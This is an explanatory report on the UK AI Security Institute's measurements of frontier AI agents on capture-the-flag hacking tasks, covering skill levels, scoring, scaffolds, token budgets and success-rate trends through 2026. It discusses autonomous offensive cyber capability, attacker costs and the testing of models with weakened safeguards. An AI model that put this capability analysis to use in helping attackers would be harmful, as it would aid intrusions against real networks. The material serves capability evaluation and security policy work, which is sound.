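# UK AI Security Institute figures on AI success at apprentice- and expert-level hacking tasks

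## What the Institute measured and what it reported

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, including hacking. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, began testing in November 2023, and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Most of the models it tests are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models.

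On 18 December 2025 the Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (the Trends Report), its first public account of how these models had changed over two years of testing. Until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its blog post from the same day, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report covers hacking, chemistry, biology, persuasion and several other subjects. Its most quoted figures come from the hacking chapters. They cover how often the best models complete tasks suited to a junior security professional, whether any model can complete tasks suited to a veteran, and how fast the length of task a model can finish on its own is growing.

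### How the Institute gets hold of models

AISI depends on the companies that build frontier models for access to them. Voluntary agreements give it access before deployment, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (October 2026). In practice, a company lets AISI's software send text to a model on the company's servers and read the replies. Some tests happen before release and some after. Two early cases that AISI lists on its blog are an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 a month later. AISI tested both before deployment with its US counterpart.

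AISI notes in an appendix that it received some models early, or "with different safeguards to those implemented on the publicly available version". Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as training it to refuse. A model that refuses a hacking task fails it, even if it is able to do it. Testing a version with fewer refusals therefore comes closer to measuring ability, but may overstate what an ordinary user could get the public version to do. AISI does not mark which of its results came from such versions.

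Other limits lower the scores. AISI often could not fine-tune the models (train them further on a particular kind of task), did not give them as much computing time as they could have used, and did not always build special software around them. AISI thinks it may be underestimating what the models can do at their best.

A company can also decline to let AISI test a model before release. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI that chance, which it had never done before, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A government spokesperson replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the week before. Reports followed that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. In October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to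 new AI models for safety tests* relayed a Telegraph story that the White House had reversed its position, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

None of this changes the 2025 figures, but it bears on whether AISI can continue the series, because a line that tracks the best model at each date is inaccurate when the best model is missing. Pre-release testing was still under way in December 2026, when *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) drew on it to study how well people can monitor AI agents.

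### What the Trends Report drew on

AISI had by then studied more than 30 frontier systems, a total that covers all its subjects, not only hacking. The Trends Report focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. It pools the results without naming the models or the companies behind them, and it omits details of the high-risk tasks to avoid aiding misuse.

The reasons for this are decent, but outside readers can't look up which model reached a given score, compare the score with the developer's own published tests, or run the same tasks again. They mostly have to take the figures on the Institute's authority. The Institute has since been more open, and it names the models in its 2026 posts on hacking.

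### A harmless example of a task

Suppose a computer holds a folder of holiday photographs and one locked document. The password is the name of the town in the oldest photograph. The document contains the phrase "blue heron at noon", which nobody would guess, so anyone who reports it must have opened the document.

This is a capture-the-flag exercise, and the phrase is the flag. The format has long been used to train and test hackers. It is convenient because a program can mark the answer by checking whether it matches the flag. Real exercises replace the photographs with something harder. AISI mentions finding and exploiting flaws in code, getting round cryptographic checks and developing malicious software.

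A language model by itself only produces text. Given the puzzle above, it could explain how to look for the password but couldn't carry out the search. An agent is a model that can act over many steps because the software around it, called a scaffold, gives it instructions and a set of tools. When the model writes a command to list the files, the scaffold runs the command and returns the list. The model then requests the oldest photograph, and the scaffold returns the caption. This continues until the model submits a phrase or uses up its allowance of tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes text. The file list, the caption and the model's working notes all count towards that allowance.

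The Trends Report measures task length throughout by the time a competent person would need. A puzzle that would take that person five minutes is a five-minute task, even if the agent finishes it in twenty seconds.

Opening the document takes one skill, or at most two. A real intrusion takes many, in the right order. Put the same document on a machine in the accounts department of an invented firm, and start the agent outside the firm's network. It now has to:

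- get in, perhaps through a poorly protected machine at the front desk;
- move from that machine through the network to the one in accounts;
- work out which of thousands of files is the one that matters, and open it;
- stay unnoticed by the people and programs that watch for intruders.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which testers can set an agent a long sequence of attack steps. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each of five stages will pass all five only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), assuming the result at one stage doesn't affect the next. A high success rate on single tasks therefore doesn't imply an equally high rate on whole attacks. In December 2025 AISI reported that agents' scores were rising on its single tasks but that they still had trouble on its ranges. All three of the well-known figures come from the single tasks, which AISI now calls its narrow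 cyber suite.

### The three claims as AISI worded them

In its executive summary, AISI writes that models "can now complete apprentice-level tasks 50% of the time on average", up from "just over 10% of the time in early 2024". Apprentice-level means, roughly, suited to someone in the first few years of a security career. The chapter on hacking restricts the claim to "the best AI models" and starts from a success rate below 9% in late 2023. The two starting figures are consistent, since they are a few months apart and the rate was rising. The restriction to the best models matters more, because the 50% describes the leading models at the end of 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for the typical chatbot of that time.

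AISI reports that in 2025 it tested "the first model that could successfully complete expert-level tasks", which it describes as "typically requiring over 10 years of experience for a human practitioner". In its chapter on hacking, AISI describes the same model as the first able to complete "any" expert-level tasks. It gives no success rate with this claim, which would be true even if the model had completed only one or two expert-level tasks and failed the rest.

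The UK government's press release of the same day, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes a model completing one expert-level task "requiring up to 10 years of experience". This wording reverses the threshold, because AISI's expert level begins at ten years and a task that needs up to ten years would belong to the level below. The Trends Report's wording is better to quote for this result.

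AISI reports that the length of cyber task that models can complete unassisted, "expressed as how long they would take a human expert", is "doubling roughly every eight months". Unassisted means without human direction; the agents still had their tools. Later in the report, AISI adds some conditions that the summary leaves out: a task counts as within reach if a model has a 50% chance of completing it, the human times are experts' estimates, and eight months is "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, so the true pace could be faster. On this measure, the tasks within reach of the best models grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.

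The sentence "Performance in some areas is doubling every eight months", near the top of the executive summary, has probably caused some confusion. It refers to the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, not to their success rate. A success rate couldn't keep doubling for long, because once it reaches 50% it can double only once more.

These figures are now out of date. The 50% figure dates from late 2025, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months as of February and reported that two newer models were well ahead of even that trend.

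### Why a government tracks these numbers

AISI calls hacking abilities dual-use because a person or model that can find a flaw in a program can repair it or break in through it. A government has a stake in both outcomes, because it runs networks that others attack and would like the people who defend hospitals and power companies to have good tools before criminals do. Officials already ask how much training a person needs to become a dangerous attacker, and grading tasks by the human experience they call for helps address that question. If a model can supply part of the training, the answer changes, but scores on practice tasks alone are not enough to show by how much.

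The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists more immediate uses for the findings. Officials intend them to inform policy and guide dealings with AI developers, who can use the results to strengthen safeguards and decide what to release. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on defending computer networks, to follow developments and prepare for threats. The Trends Report makes no policy recommendations. AISI is not a regulator, and it writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, so its findings have an effect to the extent that ministers, companies and other governments find them convincing.

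AISI states that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast" and is meant to show broad trends, "not benchmark or compare specific models or developers". The UK government said in its press release that the findings also do not assess real-world AI risks today, since they come from controlled tests.

The disclaimer about forecasting is slightly at odds with reporting a doubling time, which encourages readers to extend the trend. AISI writes in its companion post that the trends may not continue, but that "we must take seriously the possibility that they will". The eight-month figure is best read as a summary of what AISI had seen by late 2025, and any claim that the trend will continue needs separate evidence. Extending the trend into 2026 would have given estimates that were too low.

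### Whether a second edition has appeared

AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, and the government's press release described the report as "becoming a regular publication". The 2025 edition appears to have been the only one as of early December 2026. AISI's blog index listed no second edition in late November 2026, and a page the Institute published on 2 December still had a banner linking to the Trends Report without naming an edition.

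The newer results are spread across separate posts on the blog. The May 2026 post covers doubling times, and others cover single models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another covers how far freely downloadable models trail the leading ones at hacking, and another covers how scores rise when testers let agents use more computing power. This rise complicates any comparison with 2025, because a newer model may score higher partly because testers let it work for longer.

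## Grading hacking tasks by the skill a person would need

AISI sorts its hacking tasks into four difficulty levels, according to how much skill and experience a person would need to complete them. The terms "apprentice-level" and "expert-level" in the well-known figures refer to these levels. AISI defines them in a glossary near the end of the Trends Report:

| Level | What a person would need | People AISI compares it to |
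|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Little or no knowledge of security, but some technical ability, at anything from high school to university standard | A data analyst or an engineer |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years of professional security experience, and at least university-level knowledge of security | Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic cyber criminals |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years of professional experience, or technical expertise in one part of the field | Ransomware developers, analysts in a security operations centre |
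| Expert | At least 10 years of experience, and deep knowledge of different areas of attack and defence | Veterans of the field |

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and a security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's network for intruders. The practitioner level therefore covers both attackers and defenders. AISI names no kind of attacker for the expert level. It doesn't compare that level to hackers who work for governments, who usually have colleagues and funding as well as experience.

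A specialist in one part of the field can count as a practitioner with less than three years of experience, so the levels don't depend only on time. Someone also has to judge how much skill a task requires, and AISI's Trends Report doesn't explain who does this or what happens when the judges disagree. A task near the boundary between two levels could probably have been assigned to either.

### Which definitions to use

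The executive summary of the Trends Report conflicts with the glossary. In the summary's list of milestones, AISI gives the apprentice level as "<1 year of experience" in both the web and PDF editions.

The glossary's one to three years is the better reading. If apprentice meant less than a year, no level would cover people with between one and three years of experience, because the practitioner level starts at three. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI's July 2026 comparison of freely downloadable models with the leading closed ones, also gives one to three years in a footnote. The choice affects how impressive the 50% figure is. The best models of late 2025 completed half of the apprentice tasks, which would suit a beginner by the summary's definition but a working professional by the glossary's.

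Ten years of experience is the minimum for the expert level, although the government's press release uses "up to". The July 2026 footnote also gives ten years as a minimum, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) refers to "10 years' worth of experience", which fits a minimum better than a maximum.

### What the narrow cyber suite contains

The tasks in the narrow cyber suite cover four main skills:

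- reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original source code;
- web exploitation, or breaking into websites and the software behind them;
- cryptography, here mostly a matter of defeating codes;
- vulnerability research and exploitation, which means finding flaws in software and making use of them.

AISI chose this kind of test partly because it is quick to mark. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that AISI often has only a short time with a model before release and wants to learn as much as it can. At the time, AISI had adapted some tasks from public hacking competitions and commissioned others. Public tasks already have a measure of difficulty, since hundreds of people may have tried them and the organisers know how long the first solution took. But competitors often publish their solutions, and a model may have been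 trained on them. Commissioned tasks avoid most of that problem, and AISI can design them around the risks it cares about, but it has to find people to try them.

The suite has a basic and an advanced part. AISI built the advanced part, which contains the practitioner and expert tasks, with the security companies Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The basic part appears to consist of the two lower levels, which AISI charts separately. The leading models could complete all the basic tasks by February 2026 at the latest, so any differences between newer models must come from the advanced part.

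AISI builds and runs its hacking tests with Inspect Cyber, a framework it has made public. AISI's *Inspect Cyber*, the post that announced the framework, says that teams kept rewriting the same set-up code for every new test. The framework reduces this work to two configuration files, one describing the test and the other describing the computers it needs. A researcher can then create variants of a task, for example by changing the agent's instructions or the tools it may use, and run them on different models.

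The Inspect Cyber framework also encourages developers to check that each task has a working solution. If a mistake in the set-up makes the flag unreachable, every model will fail, and the failures will look like a lack of ability. Outsiders can use the framework to write tasks in the same format as AISI's, but it doesn't include AISI's own tasks.

### Why the task counts differ

The Trends Report gives no task count for its hacking results, but later AISI publications give several. The suite had 95 tasks when AISI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By July it had 96, but AISI used only 70 of them to compare open and closed models, so that it could include results from older models. A chart in AISI's *More compute, more capability*, also from mid-2026, covers 78 tasks, but that isn't the size of the suite,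 because the chart plots the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve each task and so leaves out any task that no agent had solved.

The 70-task set contains 18 tasks at the technical non-expert level, 25 at apprentice, 19 at practitioner and 8 at expert. The full suite seems to have many more expert tasks. The Decoder gives expert-level scores of 71.4%, 68.6%, 52.4% and 48.6% for four models, which match 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105. If AISI made five attempts at each task, as it did in its other tests that spring, there would have been 21 expert tasks. This is an inference from rounded percentages, but no other plausible number of tasks fits all four scores.

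Solving one more expert task on every attempt raises a model's score by 12.5 percentage points if there are 8 such tasks, but by less than 5 points if there are 21. An expert-level score from the 70-task set therefore shouldn't be compared with one from the full suite, even though both carry the same label.

A single model's score can also differ between publications. AISI reported an expert-level success rate of 73% for Claude Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), but 68.6% when it later published results for GPT-5.5. A change in the tasks or a new set of attempts could explain the difference. Comparisons between models are safest within one chart, where AISI has normally given them the same tasks.

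### A 12-hour task that took a model ten minutes

One task AISI has publicly described is a reverse-engineering problem. The solver receives a compiled program, written in the language Rust, that a person can't easily read. To decode it, the solver has to build a disassembler, a tool that turns machine instructions into a readable form. Disassemblers already exist for all common kinds of computer, so having to build one suggests that the program was in an unusual format.

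A human expert took about 12 hours to do this task, which is also the length AISI gives for the longest task in the suite. According to an Ars Technica report quoted on the technology news site Slashdot, GPT-5.5 solved it without human help in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, at a cost of $1.73.

A task's skill level, its length and its difficulty for a model are separate measurements. The level, such as "expert-level", describes how much a person must have learned before starting. The length, such as "12 hours", is how long the work takes someone who has learned it. AISI can find out how hard the task is for a model only by running the model and seeing how often it succeeds and how many tokens it uses.

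A task that takes longer does not necessarily require more experience. Suppose the folder of holiday photographs from earlier holds 5,000 undated pictures, and the solver has to put them in order by comparing the clothes and cars. Almost anyone could do this, but it might take days. Now suppose there is only one picture, and the solver has to name the town from the shape of a church tower. A person who has studied churches for ten years might need ten seconds, while most other people would never work it out. A model might recognise the tower at once but run out of tokens halfway through the 5,000 pictures, and another might sort all the pictures but fail to recognise the tower.

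The 12 hours don't show which level the Rust task belongs to, because a job can take that long either because it needs rare knowledge or because it is laborious. Building a disassembler probably involves both, and a model that writes code quickly would be expected to save the most time on the laborious part.

The measures tend to rise together. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, though with a lot of variation around the trend. It calls human time "an imperfect proxy for task difficulty". It also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on between 10% and 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tasks. So no single order of difficulty holds for all models, and a task's level can't predict with certainty whether a particular model will solve it.

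Even so, there is a good reason to grade tasks by human skill. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, observes that comparing models with people makes it easier to generalise to entirely new tasks. Someone who hears that a model can do apprentice-level tasks can reasonably guess whether it can do others that AISI never tested. METR adds that many such comparisons stop being useful as models get very good. This has already happened at the two lower levels of AISI's suite, which no longer distinguish one leading model from another.

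### Whether completing expert tasks makes a model an expert

A person who completes an expert-level task can probably do many other things too, because they spent years learning the skill and picked up others along the way. A model may have the one skill without the others. For example, some phone apps can identify a rare warbler from a few seconds of song, which takes many birdwatchers years to learn, but that doesn't mean the apps could plan a survey of the marsh where the bird lives.

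AISI's definition of an expert makes it doubtful that an AI has an expert's skill just because it completes an expert-level task. The definition requires deep knowledge of different areas of attack and defence, but a single task tests one area, or a few at most. Completing tasks across the whole suite is better evidence of breadth, but AISI wrote in April 2026 that "Even expert-level CTFs [capture-the-flag tasks] only test specific skills in isolation".

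Much of an expert's work comes before the part that a task tests. In a task, the solver knows where to look, and someone has usually checked that there is something to find. An expert who examines a company's network has to decide which machines deserve attention, and may spend a week on one that has no useful flaw. Ghanem pointed out that capture-the-flag exercises rarely contain serious false leads or call for much reconnaissance, which means finding out what is on a network and how it fits together. He thought this was partly because reconnaissance is "incredibly boring" and competitors wouldn't enjoy it. He also thought reconnaissance was likely to show the most informative differences between people and models.

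Many of these exercises also use only Linux, while an expert has to cope with Windows and whatever else a company runs. The exercises tend to stop when the solver finds the flag, but a real attacker may then need to copy data out of the network, or understand how a system connects to others well enough to make something happen in the physical world. Few exercises include realistic monitoring, and Ghanem said that an agent's ability to avoid detection was probably the first thing he would want to check.

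In his February 2025 talk, he criticized capture-the-flag tests in general. AISI may have addressed some of his criticisms in the tasks it commissioned later. He noted that a developer could patch an exercise by adding a monitor or some decoy machines, but AISI mostly preferred to build its cyber ranges from scratch.

The expert-level results still matter. Security companies pay people to take programs apart and find flaws in them, and some of AISI's tasks are close to that work. AISI reported in May 2026 that defenders had seen significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. A model that does 12 hours of an expert's work for $1.73 may be more useful than the expert for that part of the job, even if it couldn't do the rest. An attacker who already knows how to do the rest could hand that part to the model.

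## Running the models and computing a success rate

Companies often keep training a model after they release it, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. For each test, AISI connects one checkpoint to a scaffold and gives it a token budget, which limits how much text it may process in one attempt. In several of its tests, AISI has used a simple scaffold called a ReAct agent, in which the model writes some reasoning before each command.

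An attempt counts as a success only if the agent finds the flag. There is no partial credit, even for an agent that was one command away from finding it.

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. For the Trends Report, AISI ran each model 10 times on each task unless a caption gives another number. A task solved in three of 10 attempts has a success rate of 0.3. AISI averages these rates across a set of tasks, such as the apprentice tasks, and reports the average as the model's score. Every task has the same weight, whether it would take a person five minutes or 12 hours.

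Finally, AISI charts each model at its release date and draws a stepped line through the best score so far. The line rises only when a model beats all the earlier ones. This is a sensible way to show the frontier, but luck can push the line slightly too high. If three equally good models come out in the same month, the line follows whichever had the luckiest attempts, and it never comes back down.

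### How precise the average is

AISI adds error bars to many of its charts. To calculate them, it divides the standard deviation of the tasks' success rates (a measure of how spread out they are) by the square root of the number of tasks:

standard error = s / √n

Suppose a model's success rates on five tasks are 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.0. The mean is 0.50. The rates differ from it by 0.5, 0.3, 0, −0.3 and −0.5, and the squares of these differences add up to 0.68. Dividing by four (one less than the number of tasks) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.41. The standard error is 0.41 / √5, or about 0.18, so the score is 0.50 ± 0.18.

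That is a wide margin, and running the same five tasks more often would hardly narrow it, because most of it comes from the differences between tasks. A different five might have been easier or harder. Four times as many tasks would roughly halve the error. AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models used 25 apprentice tasks, so the standard error on a score of 50% could be as large as 10 percentage points. AISI warns readers not to make much of small differences between data points.

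The formula treats the tasks as independent. If several cryptography tasks depend on the same trick, a model that doesn't know the trick will fail all of them, so the true uncertainty is larger than the error bar. The error bar also doesn't cover anything AISI kept the same throughout a test, such as the scaffold and token budget.

### Two ways to score 50%

Models with very different abilities can have the same 50% average. For example, two models might each attempt 10 tasks 10 times. Model A solves five of the tasks every time and never solves the other five, while Model B has an even chance of success on every attempt at every task. Both should score about 50%, but the standard error would be about 0.17 for A and typically about 0.05 for B.

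An attacker who can keep trying would prefer B, because five attempts at any task would succeed at least once about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 0.97). A would fail at half of the tasks no matter how often the attacker tried. But if a failed attempt would alert the defenders, A might be more useful, because the attacker could learn which tasks it always completes.

The Trends Report doesn't show which of these the best models of late 2025 resembled, though they were probably somewhere in between. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by AISI researchers, measures the two separately. It defines "reach" as the share of tasks that a model solves on at least two of five attempts, and "reliability" as how often the model solves the tasks within its reach. On AISI's hacking tasks, newer models improved on both measures,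 especially on harder tasks. A rising average therefore reflects both success on tasks that models could not do before and more frequent success on tasks that they could already do some of the time.

### How much the scaffold matters

For the Trends Report, AISI also tested how far a better scaffold could raise a leading model's scores. Its staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold. They changed the tool the agent uses to run commands and rewrote its instructions, drawing on CAPEC, a public catalogue of attack methods. They also altered the agent's structure to help it with longer tasks. They then compared the new scaffold with their previous best one, allowing each 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

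The new scaffold raised the model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. It also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that AISI's non-optimised scaffold needed.

It is unclear which tasks AISI used to measure the gain. In the main text, AISI reports the gain on its "development set", but the chart's caption describes that set as a separate group of tasks on which staff had tuned the scaffold. If AISI measured the gain on the tasks it had used for tuning, part of it may come from changes that suited only those tasks. A gain on separate tasks, as the caption implies, would be stronger evidence. AISI also reports the experiment for only one model, and the same changes might help another model less.

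Results from outside hacking suggest that better scaffolding does raise success rates. On SWE-bench, a public test in which models fix faults in software, AISI compared the best model in a minimal scaffold with the best agent anyone had built. The gap was largest in late 2024, when good scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and has since narrowed. AISI couldn't tell whether newer models need less help, the test had become too easy to show a difference, or people hadn't yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

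A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. If a tester improves the scaffold between two models, some of the second model's lead will come from the scaffold. Using the same simple scaffold for both avoids this, but the scores will be lower than a determined user could achieve.

### The mid-2026 study of token budgets

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested how scores change when models get much larger token budgets. Their June 2026 paper is the main technical source for AISI's post *More compute, more capability*. The paper covers 12 models and seven tests, though only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took all seven.

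On the five tests outside hacking, the researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model made 10 attempts at every task. In five of these attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other five they only acknowledged that it had answered. A model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary written by the model, so the attempt could continue past the limit of what the model can read at once.

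The hacking results came from tests that AISI had already run under similar rules, with five attempts per task. These tests always gave the models feedback on whether they had succeeded. This is realistic enough for hacking, since an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

The gains in the table are averages across models. Each is the percentage-point rise in success rate when the budget increases from the top of the range typical of published tests to the study's limit.

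| Test | Subject | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's limit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work on a computer's command line | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
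| HealthBench (hard questions) | Medicine | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| AISI's capture-the-flag tasks | Hacking skills | 71 | – | 50 million | All 10 models still improving |
| The Last Ones | An attack on a simulated network | 1 | – | 100 million | 3 of 5 models still improving |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam differ between models by almost as much as the average gain. AISI reports a much larger gain, about 25%, on the two software tests in its post, but that comes from raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million. Published software tests already allow about 10 million tokens or more, so their results miss little of that gain.

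The medical questions show that extra tokens don't always help. According to AISI, they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. A model can't test its answer to a medical question this way.

Agents can check nearly everything they do in hacking tasks, and all 10 models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The study counted a model as still improving if its score rose by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low threshold. Even so, the study didn't find any model's maximum score.

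### What the extra tokens buy

AISI had seen the same thing a few months earlier, when it worked with Irregular, one of the companies that helped build its harder tasks. In AISI's part of that work, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. That would be about six tasks in a set of 71.

The success rate also rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. There are between four and five doublings from 2 to 50 million, so each would add a little over five percentage points. But each doubling takes twice as many tokens as the one before, and the last five points would take about 25 million.

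In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues explain this steady rise by looking at individual tasks. For any one task, the number of tokens a model needs varies fairly little between successful attempts, on a scale of doublings. Success is unlikely below that amount and much more likely above it. If one task needs about 1 million tokens, another 2 million, another 4 million, and so on, each doubling of the budget makes one more task likely to be solved. The average success rate then climbs in a nearly straight line, even though each task switches from mostly failed to mostly solved.

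The tasks that need the most tokens tend to be the ones that take people longest, and AISI has put this relationship into a formula. Using the cheapest success on each of 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, it found a power law:

tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b

Here c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If b is 1.0, a task that takes a person 10 times as long needs 10 times as many tokens. If b is 0.7, it needs about five times as many.

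AISI illustrates this by saying that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work. These examples rise faster than its own formula allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so even with b at 1.0, a week's work should need 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute's work, or millions to tens of millions. AISI probably meant the examples loosely. A test by the research group Epoch, which AISI cites, gives some separate evidence for the billions. In that test, a model used up to 1 billion tokens on software work that would take an engineer weeks.

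AISI marked the power law as forthcoming work and didn't give details of the fit. The data leave out tasks that no agent solved. Some of these may be long tasks that needed more tokens than any agent was given, so the true relationship could be steeper than the fitted one.

An attempt that uses more tokens isn't necessarily more likely to succeed. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of coding agents on 500 software tasks, found that token use varied widely between attempts and that using more didn't bring higher success rates. This is compatible with AISI's results, because a larger token budget only lets an attempt continue when it would otherwise have stopped, and an agent that is stuck may use many tokens and still fail.

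Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why spending on AI agents is rising. Agents are taking on bigger tasks, for which a person would also charge more, and they may also cost more relative to a person on a given task. AISI's power law concerns the size of the task and doesn't show that agents are becoming more expensive compared with people.

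### Why newer models gain more

In the work with Irregular, AISI found that models released in November 2025 made better use of large token budgets than earlier models did. Older models tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, and in those cases extra tokens only prolonged the failure. Extra tokens are useful when a model can notice a dead end and go back.

AISI limited its conclusions because it couldn't precisely separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's and had too few attempts to estimate the success rates accurately. The later study by McFadyen and colleagues supports the main finding with more models. It found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, mostly because they could solve harder tasks and solved them more consistently.

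When AISI raised the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million, the length of hacking task that one recent model could complete with 80% reliability rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours.

### The case for and against a low cap

AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates how quickly the length of tasks they can complete is growing. The Trends Report does not give a token limit for its scores on apprentice- and expert-level tasks.

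An agent could use up the 2.5 million token cap quickly. In the mid-2026 study, the budget counted the tokens the model read as well as those it wrote, and an agent normally rereads its history at each step. If this cap is counted the same way, an agent with a history of 100,000 tokens would reach it in 25 steps.

AISI says it keeps the cap so that results are comparable over time and some tasks remain unsolved. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. METR accepts this as a legitimate reason to fix the budget, but notes that fixed-budget scores become less useful when performance keeps improving at high budgets, as it does on AISI's hacking tasks.

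The cap can make a model look less skilled than it is. Under the cap, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, but not the sixth. When AISI removed the cap, the model solved the sixth on every attempt too, so its earlier failures came from the cap rather than a lack of skill.

A cap also affects comparisons between models, and can make progress look slower or faster. It lowers the scores of newer models more than those of older ones, which makes progress look slower. But newer models also tend to use fewer tokens on the hacking tasks they can solve. A model that used fewer tokens but couldn't solve any new tasks would still score higher under a cap, because it would finish more tasks before reaching the limit. AISI's results suggest that the cap makes progress look slower overall, since the trend for recent models is steeper at 50 million tokens.

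The low cap is not a realistic limit on attackers, because almost any criminal could afford a higher one. AISI reported in March 2026 that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing costs more because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each. Jorgensen and colleagues describe a full evaluation with 107 tasks, five attempts per task and 50 million tokens per attempt. At $10 each, the 535 attempts would cost over $5,000 for every model.

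Irregular suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all the attempts divided by the number that succeed. If 10 attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $50. With a very small budget, this figure is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money goes mainly to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is reasonable for estimating what an attack would cost, but may be too small for finding the hardest task a model can do.

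The capped series is worth keeping because it shows whether models are improving under the same conditions. Results at higher budgets are more informative about what a model could do for someone willing to spend $60. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets. AISI says it now tests frontier models at several budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks.

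The institute is also looking for ways to predict those results with less compute. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 attempts cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The researchers could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which may be the more important question for a security agency.

### Which version, and on what date

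The horizontal axis on the charts in AISI's Trends Report shows when each model first came out. For some models from before 2025, the score plotted at that date comes from a checkpoint that the company released later.

Suppose a model released in March 2023 would have solved 4% of a set of tasks at launch, but AISI tested a later, improved version that solved 8%. The chart then shows 8% in March 2023, when no version of the model could do that well. If the best model of late 2025 solves 50%, the success rate appears to have grown about sixfold when it actually grew more than twelvefold.

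AISI acknowledges that it may therefore be underestimating the pace of progress. That assumes later checkpoints are better at hacking, which is likely but not certain. A company might also have trained a later version to refuse more requests, which would lower its score and lead AISI to overestimate progress instead. Because the Trends Report doesn't name its models, outsiders can't tell which points are affected or by how much.

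The version tested still matters for recent models. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and the newer one had better hacking results. McFadyen and colleagues used the newer checkpoint, so their Mythos Preview results come from a slightly different system than the one in AISI's first report.

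## How success rates changed from 2023 to 2026

Between late 2023 and April 2026, the best models' success rate on AISI's apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% to over 85%. On expert-level tasks, it rose from zero to about 70% in one year. The apprentice scores are fairly comparable with one another, but the expert scores are less so because AISI raised the token budget and added tasks as testing went on.

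### The apprentice-level scores

| When the best model came out | Success rate on apprentice tasks |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Under 9% |
| Early 2024 | Just over 10% |
| October to December 2024 | Above 20% |
| July to September 2025 | 50% |
| April 2026 | Above 85% |

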